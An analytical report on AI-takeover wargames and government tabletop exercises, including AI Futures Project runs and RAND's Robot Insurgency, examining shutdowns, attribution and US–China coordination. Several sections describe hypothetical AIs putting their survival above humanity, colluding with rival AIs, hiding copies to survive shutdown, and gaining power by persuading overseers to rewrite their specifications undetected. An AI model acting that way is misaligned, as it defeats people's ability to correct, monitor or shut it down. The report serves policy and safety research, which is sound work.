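The earliest of the five runs took place in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference, before AI 2027 came out. In *AI #92: Behind the Curve*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In the game, the United States combined its AI work into one national project, and Altman lost the struggle for control of it to Elon Musk on a dice roll. Mowshowitz then had to play Musk.

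The run ended well for humanity, but Mowshowitz credits the first roll much more than the human players. That roll gave the AIs values close to true morality. When his side took its safety concerns to the president, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and Mowshowitz thinks misaligned AIs would have blocked a stricter one. This run would count as a success in a tally of endings, even though the same decisions would have led to disaster after a different roll.

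Mowshowitz also found the pull towards trusting the AIs stronger than he had expected. In his view, an AI can gain power without manipulating anyone, just by seeming helpful and aligned, because anyone who refuses its help falls behind rivals who accept it. The players can see that they are all taking the same risk, but no individual player has a reason to stop. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, and it could leave a government with no independent way to check the advice it receives when an AI turns hostile.

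The run is better evidence about the people at the conference than about national governments. Mowshowitz had heard that the one earlier group with something like a national security background had a rather hopeful run, and he wanted to see whether that would happen again. That account is second-hand and covers a single group, but it is a reason not to assume that officials would play as AI researchers do.

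### An AI that put its own survival first

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in another run. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played a president, another played a chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. The dice gave the AI a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

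An AI like this could behave well for months, because it would face the choice only when someone tried to replace it or switch it off. Safety tests that never threatened it might show only good behaviour. An attempt to shut it down could then turn it into a rogue AI after people had come to depend on it. Governments therefore have a reason to test how an AI reacts to a shutdown while they can still carry one out.

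Adler acknowledges that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The exercise starts with China running its own copy of the American AI, so an AI that fears its owners may be able to approach the other copy as well as humans.

### Deals between AIs

Two AIs with rival owners have a common interest if both expect their owners to replace them. Each might help the other survive, for example by hiding a copy of it or by giving its own government advice that protects them both. Rival owners usually think of their AIs as weapons or workers on their own side, so governments in an arms race might not notice that their AIs had formed a coalition.

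The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) works through a version of this in a written scenario rather than a game. It changes the AI 2027 story so that an AI named Agent-4 resists when people move against it. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government reacts somewhat more competently and that AI persuasion plays a larger role. Agent-4 and another misaligned AI, Deep-2, eventually agree to a treaty with Elara, an AI that American leaders use. Under the treaty, which another AI called Consensus-1 enforces, humanity keeps the Earth and the two misaligned AIs get the rest of space.

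One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario found the deal unconvincing for two reasons. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove to Elara that they had the power they claimed, but they were building weapons of mass destruction in secret, and proof would expose them. Other countries would also wonder why the United States was giving up its lead, and might refuse to sign a treaty if they did not understand how it would be enforced. Human rivals face the same difficulties in arms control, where showing an opponent what a weapon can do may help the opponent counter it.

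AIs might be able to solve part of the problem. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that two AIs could agree to edit each other's weights so that both would want to keep to a treaty. Human governments have nothing comparable. If each AI could check the other's edit, the edits would make their promises more reliable after they had reached an agreement, but would not help them demonstrate their strength beforehand without giving secrets away.

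The runs so far offer little support for collusion between AIs. In one run described below, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, but a single person played all of them and so chose both the conflict and any cooperation. Deception and doubt about promises make bargaining hard, and a person playing two AIs cannot deceive themselves or doubt their own promises. A better test would give the rival AIs to separate players and let them communicate only through channels that the players in human roles might be watching.

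### A shutdown that came too late

Another run, held in Washington, included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI went rogue so openly that, according to a participant, the players could not have hoped for a clearer warning. They agreed to shut down AI internationally and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, most players agreed that they had lost.

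Of the five runs, this one bears most directly on how rivals would respond to a rogue AI. The leaders did not ignore the warning or blame a rival for it, which are the usual worries. The states joined forces, and the players accepted the drastic measure that many people assume governments would reject, but they failed because they acted too slowly.

Shutting down software that copies itself differs from most emergency work, in which doing 99% of the job brings 99% of the benefit. If an AI has 10,000 copies and a shutdown removes 99.9% of them, ten remain. If those can find new computers, ten doublings bring the number back above 10,000. Defenders therefore have to find almost every copy, because the AI can recover from a single one. They can slow the doublings, since a very large model needs specialised chips. A copy on a few ordinary computers might run poorly or not at all, depending on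 how efficient AI has become by then.

Two features of the exercise make the Washington result weaker than it seems. Each turn covered one to three months, so a delay of "a few months" may be only one or two turns, and its length partly reflects how the designers divided up time. Players who want to cut off a data centre the same day have no way to show how fast they could do it. The defeat was also a forecast. The players judged from the final position that the copy, as a superintelligence, would probably find a way back to power by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they had not thought of, but they did not play this out. Others might have judged that a hunted AI with a few computers was in serious trouble.

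The participant also regretted that the shutdown had removed every AI that might have fought the rogue one. This is a real drawback of a total shutdown, though it is hard to say how large. Under what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, people with aligned AIs can use them to copy any strategy that a rogue AI could use to gain power, so the side with more resources should keep its advantage. If that is right, a world with many trustworthy AIs could stop a single rogue from taking power, and people would lose that advantage by shutting them all down.

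The assumption holds only if people know which of their AIs they can trust, and a conspicuous failure casts doubt on that. If all copies of a model share the same flaw, the copies kept as defenders may side with the attacker. Limiting the defenders to simple, predictable orders might not work either. The participant suspects they would then be too slow against an AI acting at superhuman speed, while giving them full freedom would hand over the power that people were trying to keep. A government could reduce the problem by choosing before a crisis which systems it would keep running, testing them in advance and putting them on isolated hardware. The players had no such plan when the shutdown began, and by then it was too late to make one.

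### Who can negotiate a pause

One participant has compared two runs in which different countries were cautious about AI. In the first, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, which the players called "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried country, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the other players behaved as people expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

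The participant attributes the difference to what each country could do if talks failed. The United States had more computing power and was likely to win a race, at some risk of an AI takeover. When the United States proposed a pause in the first run, China had little to lose by accepting almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to back it. In Optimal China, China wanted the pause but had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not fear a takeover.

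Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 and that a pause lets the United States and China divide it safely. If they race instead, there is a 40% risk that an AI takes over and both get nothing. Otherwise, the United States has a 90% chance of winning the full 100, and China has a 10% chance. Racing is worth 54 (0.6 × 0.9 × 100) to an American government that recognises the risk and 90 to one that sees no risk. China recognises the risk in both cases, so racing is worth only 6 to it (0.6 × 0.1 × 100), but it refuses any share below 20 because it won't accept American dominance.

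| | Cautious US | Unconcerned US | Unconcerned US, stronger China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk as the US sees it | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| US chance of beating China | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Value of racing to the US | 54 | 90 | 60 |
| Smallest share China will accept | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| US shares that both sides would accept | 54 to 80 | None | 60 to 76 |

In the middle column, China can leave the United States no more than 80, but the United States believes it can get 90 by racing. A China that cared only about its expected share could still make a deal by accepting between 6 and 10, but that would mean accepting American dominance. If China can reduce America's chance of winning to 60%, as in the last column, a deal becomes possible even though Washington still sees no danger. China's minimum rises to 24 because its own prospects in a race also improve. Changing American beliefs about the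 risk would also make a deal possible, without any threat, so convincing evidence of danger could matter as much as bargaining skill.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China had not been bold enough in the run. He agreed that its position was difficult, but wanted to try again with China pushing harder for a deal from the start. China would have to move quickly, because the run began only about nine months before superintelligence. As Alexander had already described, a country that expects a rival to get superintelligence first has to choose between giving in and doing something dramatic, such as striking the rival's data centres. Threatening such action might lead to a deal, but it might also lead to war, as attacks by the runner-up sometimes did in Intelligence Rising.

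During Optimal China, missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan became more important because new chips were now a larger share of what was left. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan made 3 more each month, a month's production would add 3% to the total. After the loss of 70 units, it would add 10%. A strike meant to slow the race could therefore give both countries a stronger reason to fight over the island.

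It would also delay AI progress less than the damage suggests. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, gave the organisers' best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing would make runaway AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, the nine months in this run would become about four and a half years, with a range of two and a half to six. The delay would be valuable if people used it to make AI safe, but much less so if a misaligned AI was already advising the people in charge.

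The comparison between the two runs is suggestive, but the first run started from the assumption that the United States was willing to pause. It can show that a pause is easier to negotiate when the strongest country wants one, but not whether that country would want one. The two runs may also have differed in their players and in the AI's values. Even if a coin toss had decided each outcome, this exact pattern would have had a one in four chance of occurring. The argument about alternatives is persuasive mainly because it makes sense without the runs.

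The first run resembled the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisers present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They leave several questions open, including how China's Communist Party would regard such a deal, how often comparable agreements have decayed, and how well states could detect secret projects. A four-hour run with a successful pause leaves little time for these problems to appear. Intelligence Rising, which covers a longer timescale and lets players defect in secret, gives a less encouraging picture of how well such agreements last.

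### Advice as a route to power

In Optimal China, the AI wanted power but also had some ethical limits. The American companies did not detect its misalignment because their safety tests mainly checked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It could then gain influence by giving advice. The participant observed that once AI is capable enough, everyone of strategic importance needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can use any conflict between people to advance their own goals. A president who distrusts a company, or a government that distrusts its rival, is more likely to welcome advice that confirms the suspicion.

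An AI can use this kind of influence to undermine its rules without breaking them. Each AI company writes a specification, a document on how its AI should behave, and the players used OpenAI's as their reference. Suppose an AI follows its specification but would prefer a different one. It persuades the people responsible that the document needs revising, and they change it to match the AI's values. The AI then follows the new version. A monitor that checks for disobedience would detect nothing, because the AI obeyed its instructions throughout.

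Conflict between people also decided which instructions the AIs followed. The specification ranked principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives an AI before it starts work. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered a great deal who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. An outside government trying to negotiate with the company might not have known whose orders its AIs were following.

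How much weight this deserves depends on how persuasive AI can become. Alexander sees no reason to expect human ability to be the limit. The most charming politician, like the fastest sprinter, is an extreme case in a large population, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best person alive had also reached the maximum that nature allows. Sceptics reply that it isn't clear anything could do better than history's most successful cult leaders at winning over people who would normally resist. AI may be able to exceed the human record, but Alexander's argument doesn't show how much the extra skill would help against wary officials who compare notes. The participant in Optimal China also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. Mowshowitz noticed that when such abilities appeared had a large effect on his run, so a facilitator who grants superhuman persuasion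 early can change who wins.

### How many AIs there are

Someone who read about Optimal China questioned whether the exercise had too few AIs. They expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals and similar intelligence, and thought that one to four would be a steep simplification. Copies of one model can have different goals if their operators give them different instructions.

People involved in the run replied that the number of AIs mattered less than how unevenly computing power was divided among them. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same instructions, which made them work together. They began as about 20% of all AIs and at one point exceeded 50%. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Everyone else's AIs could cause trouble or warn people but had little influence on the outcome.

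The public could use the most advanced AIs for part of the run. These AIs did not change the outcome, though one person involved thought they could have if there had been a pause. Pausing the largest companies would leave the many smaller groups with a bigger share of the AI still running. How widely AI is spread also affects who could form a coalition to contain a rogue AI. If a few groups dominate, two governments and two companies may be enough. If power is spread widely, they would need many more operators to cooperate, and somebody's AI would probably go wrong sooner. The players assumed that power would be concentrated, which is reasonable while advanced chips remain scarce and expensive, but would be less so if small systems could do most of what large ones can.

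### Games with a whole team of AIs

Two other games give the AI more than one player. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*, Kokotajlo (2023) announced a role-playing game in which all the players jointly act as a misaligned AI and a game master controls the people who oppose it. Several players can devise better schemes than one, but a single person decides how the humans respond, so the game is better suited to finding ways that an AI might escape than to learning whether rival governments would unite against it.

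The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, gives three of its roughly 40 players the role of the AI. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026), by a game designer who took part in a test in Berkeley, reports that the United States and China went to war early in the three-round game. Some players were also unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence acting for itself or people misusing powerful AI models. The designer treats this ambiguity as a fault to fix, but governments might have the same doubt in a real crisis. A version that deliberately kept the ambiguity could test how rivals decide whether an AI or people are responsible.

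A commenter who had played both games thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In both, they wished they could trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that the game master had to make too many quick decisions. When a reader suggested several ways for a cornered AI to protect itself, including anonymous leaks, the AI Futures Project replied that none of this had happened in its wargames, perhaps because the players had lacked imagination. If a strategy never appeared in these games, that is therefore poor evidence that a real AI would not use it.

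## US officials facing an attack by uncontrolled AI agents

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise opens with an attack and then moves forward by one week. Most of the games described so far move in steps of months or years, and many end before anyone has to fight a rogue AI. The players in Robot Insurgency act as the committee that would advise a US president, and they could not agree on a response until they knew who was attacking. They wanted to confront China if China was responsible, but to cooperate with China quickly if a rogue AI was.

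### The committee

RAND published its after-action report on the four runs in October 2025. Players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who discuss a crisis before the president decides. The facilitator played the national security advisor, who had called the meeting. The players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared, then recommended a response.

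Smith and colleagues list 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials made up 2 of the 14 players in the first run, 3 of 13 in the second, 1 of 12 in the third and all 11 in the fourth. Some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries, and the current officials included political appointees, civil servants and military officers. RAND looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to other national security agencies and to policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. A real committee would probably include more people who had never thought about a rogue AI and who would find it harder to believe in one.

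The after-action report lists themes and says whether each came up in one run, two runs or all four, but it doesn't give votes. Officials were the only players in the fourth run, so any point that came up in all four had at least some support from people with government experience. A point that came up in only one or two runs may have come entirely from analysts.

### Two turns, a week apart

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It targets cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical things: self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power supplies. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind them. The committee has to consider whether to take military action against the suspected states, and whether to shut down digital systems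 in case AI agents are involved.

A week later, the committee learns for certain that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and no one knows their goals.

Because RAND wrote this second briefing in advance, a group that isolated every suspect data centre on the first day would still find the agents everywhere a week later. The exercise also cannot show how long a government would take to act, since the designers set the one-week gap. Many players said that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by that stage, but they were partly reacting to how far the designers had let the agents spread. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same choices.

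Players in Robot Insurgency also don't have to decide whether there is an emergency, because the deaths in Los Angeles make that clear before play begins. In a real case, this decision could cause a long delay. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

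### Why the players needed to know who did it

The committee's preferred response depended on whom it blamed, and so did China's place in that response.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
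| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | Essential partner |

Players thought a rapid mobilisation to get ahead of China near Taiwan would make it very hard to ask Beijing for deep cooperation in the same week. If the committee mobilised first and later found out that an AI was responsible, it would have to seek help from a government it had just threatened. Whether a coalition can start therefore depends on attribution, because the United States will not invite China to join one while it suspects China of the attack.

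Officials can rarely be certain who is responsible in the first days of a cyberattack, and how sure they need to be depends on which mistake they fear more. Suppose a committee considers it three times as bad to seek cooperation with a guilty China as to confront an innocent one. It should approach Beijing only if it puts the chance of Chinese guilt below 25%, because at 25% China is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty, which exactly offsets the difference in harm. If it thought a rogue AI was 60% likely to be responsible and China 40%, it would still confront China. A committee that feared a needless war three times as much as a missed attack would approach Beijing at anything below 75%. Two groups of officials with the same intelligence could therefore make opposite choices, and a coalition could fail to form even though the AI was the main suspect.

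Waiting for better evidence is hard too. In all four runs, players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

Players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If a model had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, the technical evidence would lead to China even though the Chinese government had not attacked anyone. Washington would then need Beijing's help more than in almost any other case, because the laboratory would know the model best, but it would also have the most reason to suspect Beijing. The second turn avoids this problem by attributing the attack only to uncontrolled agents.

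Attribution predictably took up much of the first turn, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to discuss it. The players' reasoning is more informative. They concluded that the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible, which the format did not require, and their argument is sound even without the exercise.

### Would a president wait for the evidence?

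Commentators disagreed in July 2026 about how likely an AI attack of unknown origin is to start a war. Two OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes how a war could start if someone used an AI agent to take down part of the US power grid, China hawks blamed Beijing on circumstantial evidence, and a rash president retaliated. Shashank Joshi, the Washington bureau chief of *The Economist*, replied that Washington was unlikely to blame China wrongly for a non-state attack on critical infrastructure. Even if it did, he thought, the evidence suggests that retaliation usually stays limited.

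The Robot Insurgency players behaved more as Joshi would expect, keeping several suspects in mind and asking for better evidence. But NonZero objects that Joshi's view depends on a president who appoints truthful intelligence staff and listens to them. The exercise didn't test this, because nobody played the president and it ended after the players gave their advice.

They also had more time than a real committee might. US and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

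### Steps that suit any attacker

Players might not learn who was behind the attack until it was too late, so they looked for measures they would not regret whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command and communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

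This is probably the most useful practical idea in the exercise, because it separates what a government can do at once from what has to wait. Gruetzemacher later reached a similar position on different grounds, arguing that containment should still work when detection and verification work poorly. He sorts measures against an adversarial AI into three levels of severity. The mildest includes monitoring more closely, isolating particular systems and using defensive AI. The next includes splitting or closing networks and denying the AI computing power, in coordination with other countries. The most severe is shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Most of the players' steps belong near the mild end of that scale, where a wrong guess about the attacker does the least harm.

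Calling the closure of data centres "no regret" understates the potential harm, because data centres also serve hospitals and banks. Players expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects, and asked for estimates that nobody in the room could provide. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing for a deliberate shutdown by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity. This could also reduce delay, because leaders would be more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expected the harm to be manageable.

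A second limitation of these steps is that they do little about copies of the AI in other countries, because they are steps the United States can take alone. For the same reason, they don't depend on attribution. They give officials time to identify the attacker and approach other governments. Some of them may look less neutral to Chinese officials, since a country preparing to attack would also strengthen its military communications first.

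### What the committee lacked

**Targeted shutdown.** Players in all four runs wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. A targeted shutdown would require a record of what is installed where and help from the companies that make and run those systems. Some of these companies would be foreign, because many of the robots would be imports. Some players thought off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since a compromised robot may not obey a command to stop.

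In two runs, players who discussed how to prevent the crisis raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city is a valuable target for a hacker or the AI, and a government could misuse it. Companies have since begun building emergency shutdown systems for AI itself, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

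**Rapid analysis of AI models.** The committee wanted someone to capture copies of the rogue model, study them, trace their origin and develop countermeasures, all within days. Players noted that most people with these skills work for private companies and that the government would have to rely on the owners of affected networks to learn what the AI was doing. They were unsure whether the government should build its own team or partner with AI companies.

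Either arrangement would depend on companies being candid, but nobody in the exercise played a company. In Intelligence Rising, where some participants did play companies, the American ones often hid their actions from their own government. A company that suspected its model had killed 26 people might want to help, but its lawyers would have reasons to advise silence.

**Communications and backups.** Only one of the four groups pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, including the lines the committee would use to organise a response. This affects almost everything else on the list, because no one can coordinate a shutdown over a network that the AI can read or block. All four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure.

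The agents made no demands, so players had to guess their goals. The players wanted research on what might motivate a rogue AI and how to communicate with one, as well as rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

At least some players in every run wanted to keep developing AI for cyber defence during the crisis. This conflicted with the wish to shut down suspect systems, a dilemma that also arose in the AI Futures Project's Washington run. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response. The players did not reach a consensus in either run.

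Players could only identify gaps in their own knowledge, so an agency outside the room may have a plan for part of the problem, possibly a classified one. But a plan that experienced officials from several departments have never heard of is unlikely to help them much in the first hours.

### Striking back

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

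Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's authors, published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) a month after the after-action report. He considered three of the more extreme options, which could have worldwide reach and which the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He found none of them reliable.

The first was an electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many of the computers, and the damage to power supplies might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

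Shutting down the global internet looked little better. The internet has a lot of redundancy, much of it lies outside American control, and a capable AI might find ways to communicate that people could not use. A successful shutdown would slow the AI's spread but not remove the AI, and people would have to organise the rest of the response offline.

Vermeer thought specialised AI tools were more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would hunt it down and delete it. The second kind could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control.

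This verdict covers only the drastic options on the players' list. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he suggests authorities might prefer when they can identify the target. The verdict still strengthens the case for a coalition. If Washington could reliably stop a rogue AI worldwide on its own, Beijing's cooperation would be helpful but not necessary. Vermeer concludes that without such a capability, governments would have to rely on rapid local and national action, coordinated with partners and arranged before the crisis. Gruetzemacher notes that the alternative is to violate other countries' sovereignty to reach the AI there.

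A coalition would also have to last. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. An AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and if governments restored their networks before finding them, the crisis could begin again. The shutdown would hurt every country, so each would be tempted to reconnect early. Robot Insurgency ends before countries would face that temptation.

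### A back channel to China and a deterrent against it

Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel, a private line of communication outside ordinary diplomacy, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. They also asked for plans to bring in other countries, because setting up such contacts from scratch would be difficult in the time available.

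The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of a distracted United States. They asked for "flexible deterrence options", measures a government can scale up or down to discourage an attack. These might include moving ships, raising alert levels or threatening sanctions.

Each request makes sense, but they interfere with each other. Ships sent towards Taiwan to discourage an invasion could convince Chinese leaders that the offer of cooperation was a trick, or that Washington still blamed them. Cooperation could also weaken deterrence, because China would need to know which American systems the AI had entered and how in order to help contain it, and would therefore learn where American defences had failed.

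A back channel could ease the conflict by letting Washington explain a deployment before Chinese satellites spotted it and say what would lead it to withdraw the ships. Beijing could do the same. The channel would need a secure way to confirm who was speaking, because an AI inside the telephone network might block or forge messages. The channel could not prove that either side was telling the truth. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a hotline that US and Chinese experts have since proposed for incidents involving autonomous AI.

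The players recommended cooperation but never had to negotiate it. A Chinese team might have refused to discuss networks until the ships turned back, or demanded access to the American companies' models. It might also have rejected the premise that uncontrolled agents were to blame. The American players were told this as fact in the second briefing, but Beijing would have had to take Washington's word for it or reach the same conclusion independently. If the agents came from an American company, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether "rogue AI" was a cover story for an American weapon. Both governments have to accept the attribution before a coalition can form, and the exercise examined only the American side.

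RAND planned to run the scenario again with changes, such as faster attribution of the attack, better-protected infrastructure, or draft response plans for players to criticise. Faster attribution would usefully test the main finding, because if players who learned on the first day who the attacker was still mobilised against China, uncertainty could not fully explain their response. Adding a second team in Beijing would test more. RAND has the capacity to try both. Girven, who writes for its AGI team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

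## Exercises on misuse, rival programmes and company incidents

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help once they knew that nobody controlled the attacking AI. In other exercises, people are behind the danger: a rival government is racing to build AGI, criminals are misusing a model, or an AI company holds the facts about a possible accident. Players in these exercises were more divided about working with rivals. Their discussions also give a better explanation than most rogue-AI exercises of why a government might respond late.

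### A race with China to build AGI

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario begins with US intelligence agencies reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. RAND ran the scenario six times. As in Robot Insurgency, the players advised the US president and nobody played China.

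Predd and colleagues found that players disagreed about how to respond to the threat of a Chinese lead. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an entente with China, an understanding short of an alliance.

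Players also disagreed about how much the winner would gain. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first gives a lasting advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they took measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

These two disagreements match two terms in the model by Abraham and colleagues: the advantage of coming first, A − B, and the added risk of catastrophe, c. In the earlier example, with c at 10, an adviser who values coming first at 80 more than coming second should recommend accelerating, because it gains 16. Another adviser may see the same risk but expect the loser to catch up within months, and so value the lead at only 40. Accelerating then gains 8, which is less than c, so this adviser should oppose it despite agreeing completely with the first about safety. Evidence about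 how long a lead would last could settle their argument, but it would do little to persuade someone who doubts that AGI is dangerous at all.

All four Robot Insurgency groups thought cooperation with China was vital, so the same format produced agreement in this scenario and a split in Two Moonshots. The reason may be that a common enemy unites people while a rival's advantage divides them. It could also be that the danger is more visible in Robot Insurgency, where 26 people have already died, than in Two Moonshots, where the danger from AGI is a forecast that players can disbelieve. A version of Two Moonshots in which the Chinese programme had already caused a deadly accident would help to separate the two explanations.

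Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Fear of losing a race might therefore make a government act faster, but it might also lead the government to bypass the people who would have noticed a mistake. Mistakes were easy to make in this exercise, because the players had to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had already reached it. The company was asking for public money, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

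Many players wanted to help American developers with investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give them access to sensitive or even classified data. This help would have tied a government closely to companies it might later need to restrain, which became a problem for the European officials described below.

### A pandemic that began by accident

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus is released by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The AI is a tool throughout. Each of the ten runs had about 12 players.

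Shenk and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on a few judgements. Players had to decide whether AI is a "force multiplier" that worsens existing biological threats or a "game changer" that creates a different kind of threat. They debated whether governments would achieve more by restricting AI models or by focusing on the people likely to misuse them. They also argued about when to escalate or threaten retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

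Some of these options would not be available against a rogue AI. Police can arrest a terrorist and a government can threaten another state, but neither knows how to threaten an AI whose goals nobody understands. Deterrence was already hard to apply in Viral Uplift because a threat cannot stop an accident, though it might persuade a government to supervise its laboratories better.

Players considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability to build. It resembles the "no regret" steps in Robot Insurgency because it helps regardless of who released the virus. It also saves time. If cases double every five days (an invented rate), finding the outbreak 15 days earlier means facing an eighth as many. Early detection would be just as valuable against an AI that copies itself, but harder to arrange, because a company with an unauthorised copy on its servers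 may not notice it or may prefer not to tell anyone, whereas people who fall ill tend to go to a doctor.

NTI (2025), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, held another exercise on AI and biology at that year's Munich Security Conference, with senior figures from government, industry, universities and think tanks. As part of its case for holding the exercise, NTI argued that institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, lack the capabilities and agility to manage the risks. This claim was not a finding from the exercise. NTI also praised Anthropic for working to reduce the risks, but warned that other companies might be less responsible.

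### Why European officials lost time

The clearest evidence on delay comes from exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Montréal. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each country, in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns.

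In the scenario, criminals use an advanced AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable competing model appears with few safety constraints. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government can no longer reduce the danger by pressuring the developer of FlowGPT.

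The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks go from a routine problem to a national crisis. Robot Insurgency skips this stage by opening with a disaster. Suppose a country normally suffers 100 serious attacks a week and the number starts growing by 20% each week. No week looks very different from the one before. A ministry that declares a crisis when attacks have doubled will do so after four weeks, while one that waits for a fivefold increase will take nine, so the two could disagree for five weeks over the same figures.

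The officials wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. That would shorten the argument, but someone would still have to choose the level, and people might stop taking a low threshold seriously after a few false alarms. A rogue AI directing thousands of copies might also keep the total number of attacks below a government's threshold if it knew what the threshold was, which criminals working independently cannot do. A trigger based on discovering any unauthorised copy would probably be harder to evade than one based on damage.

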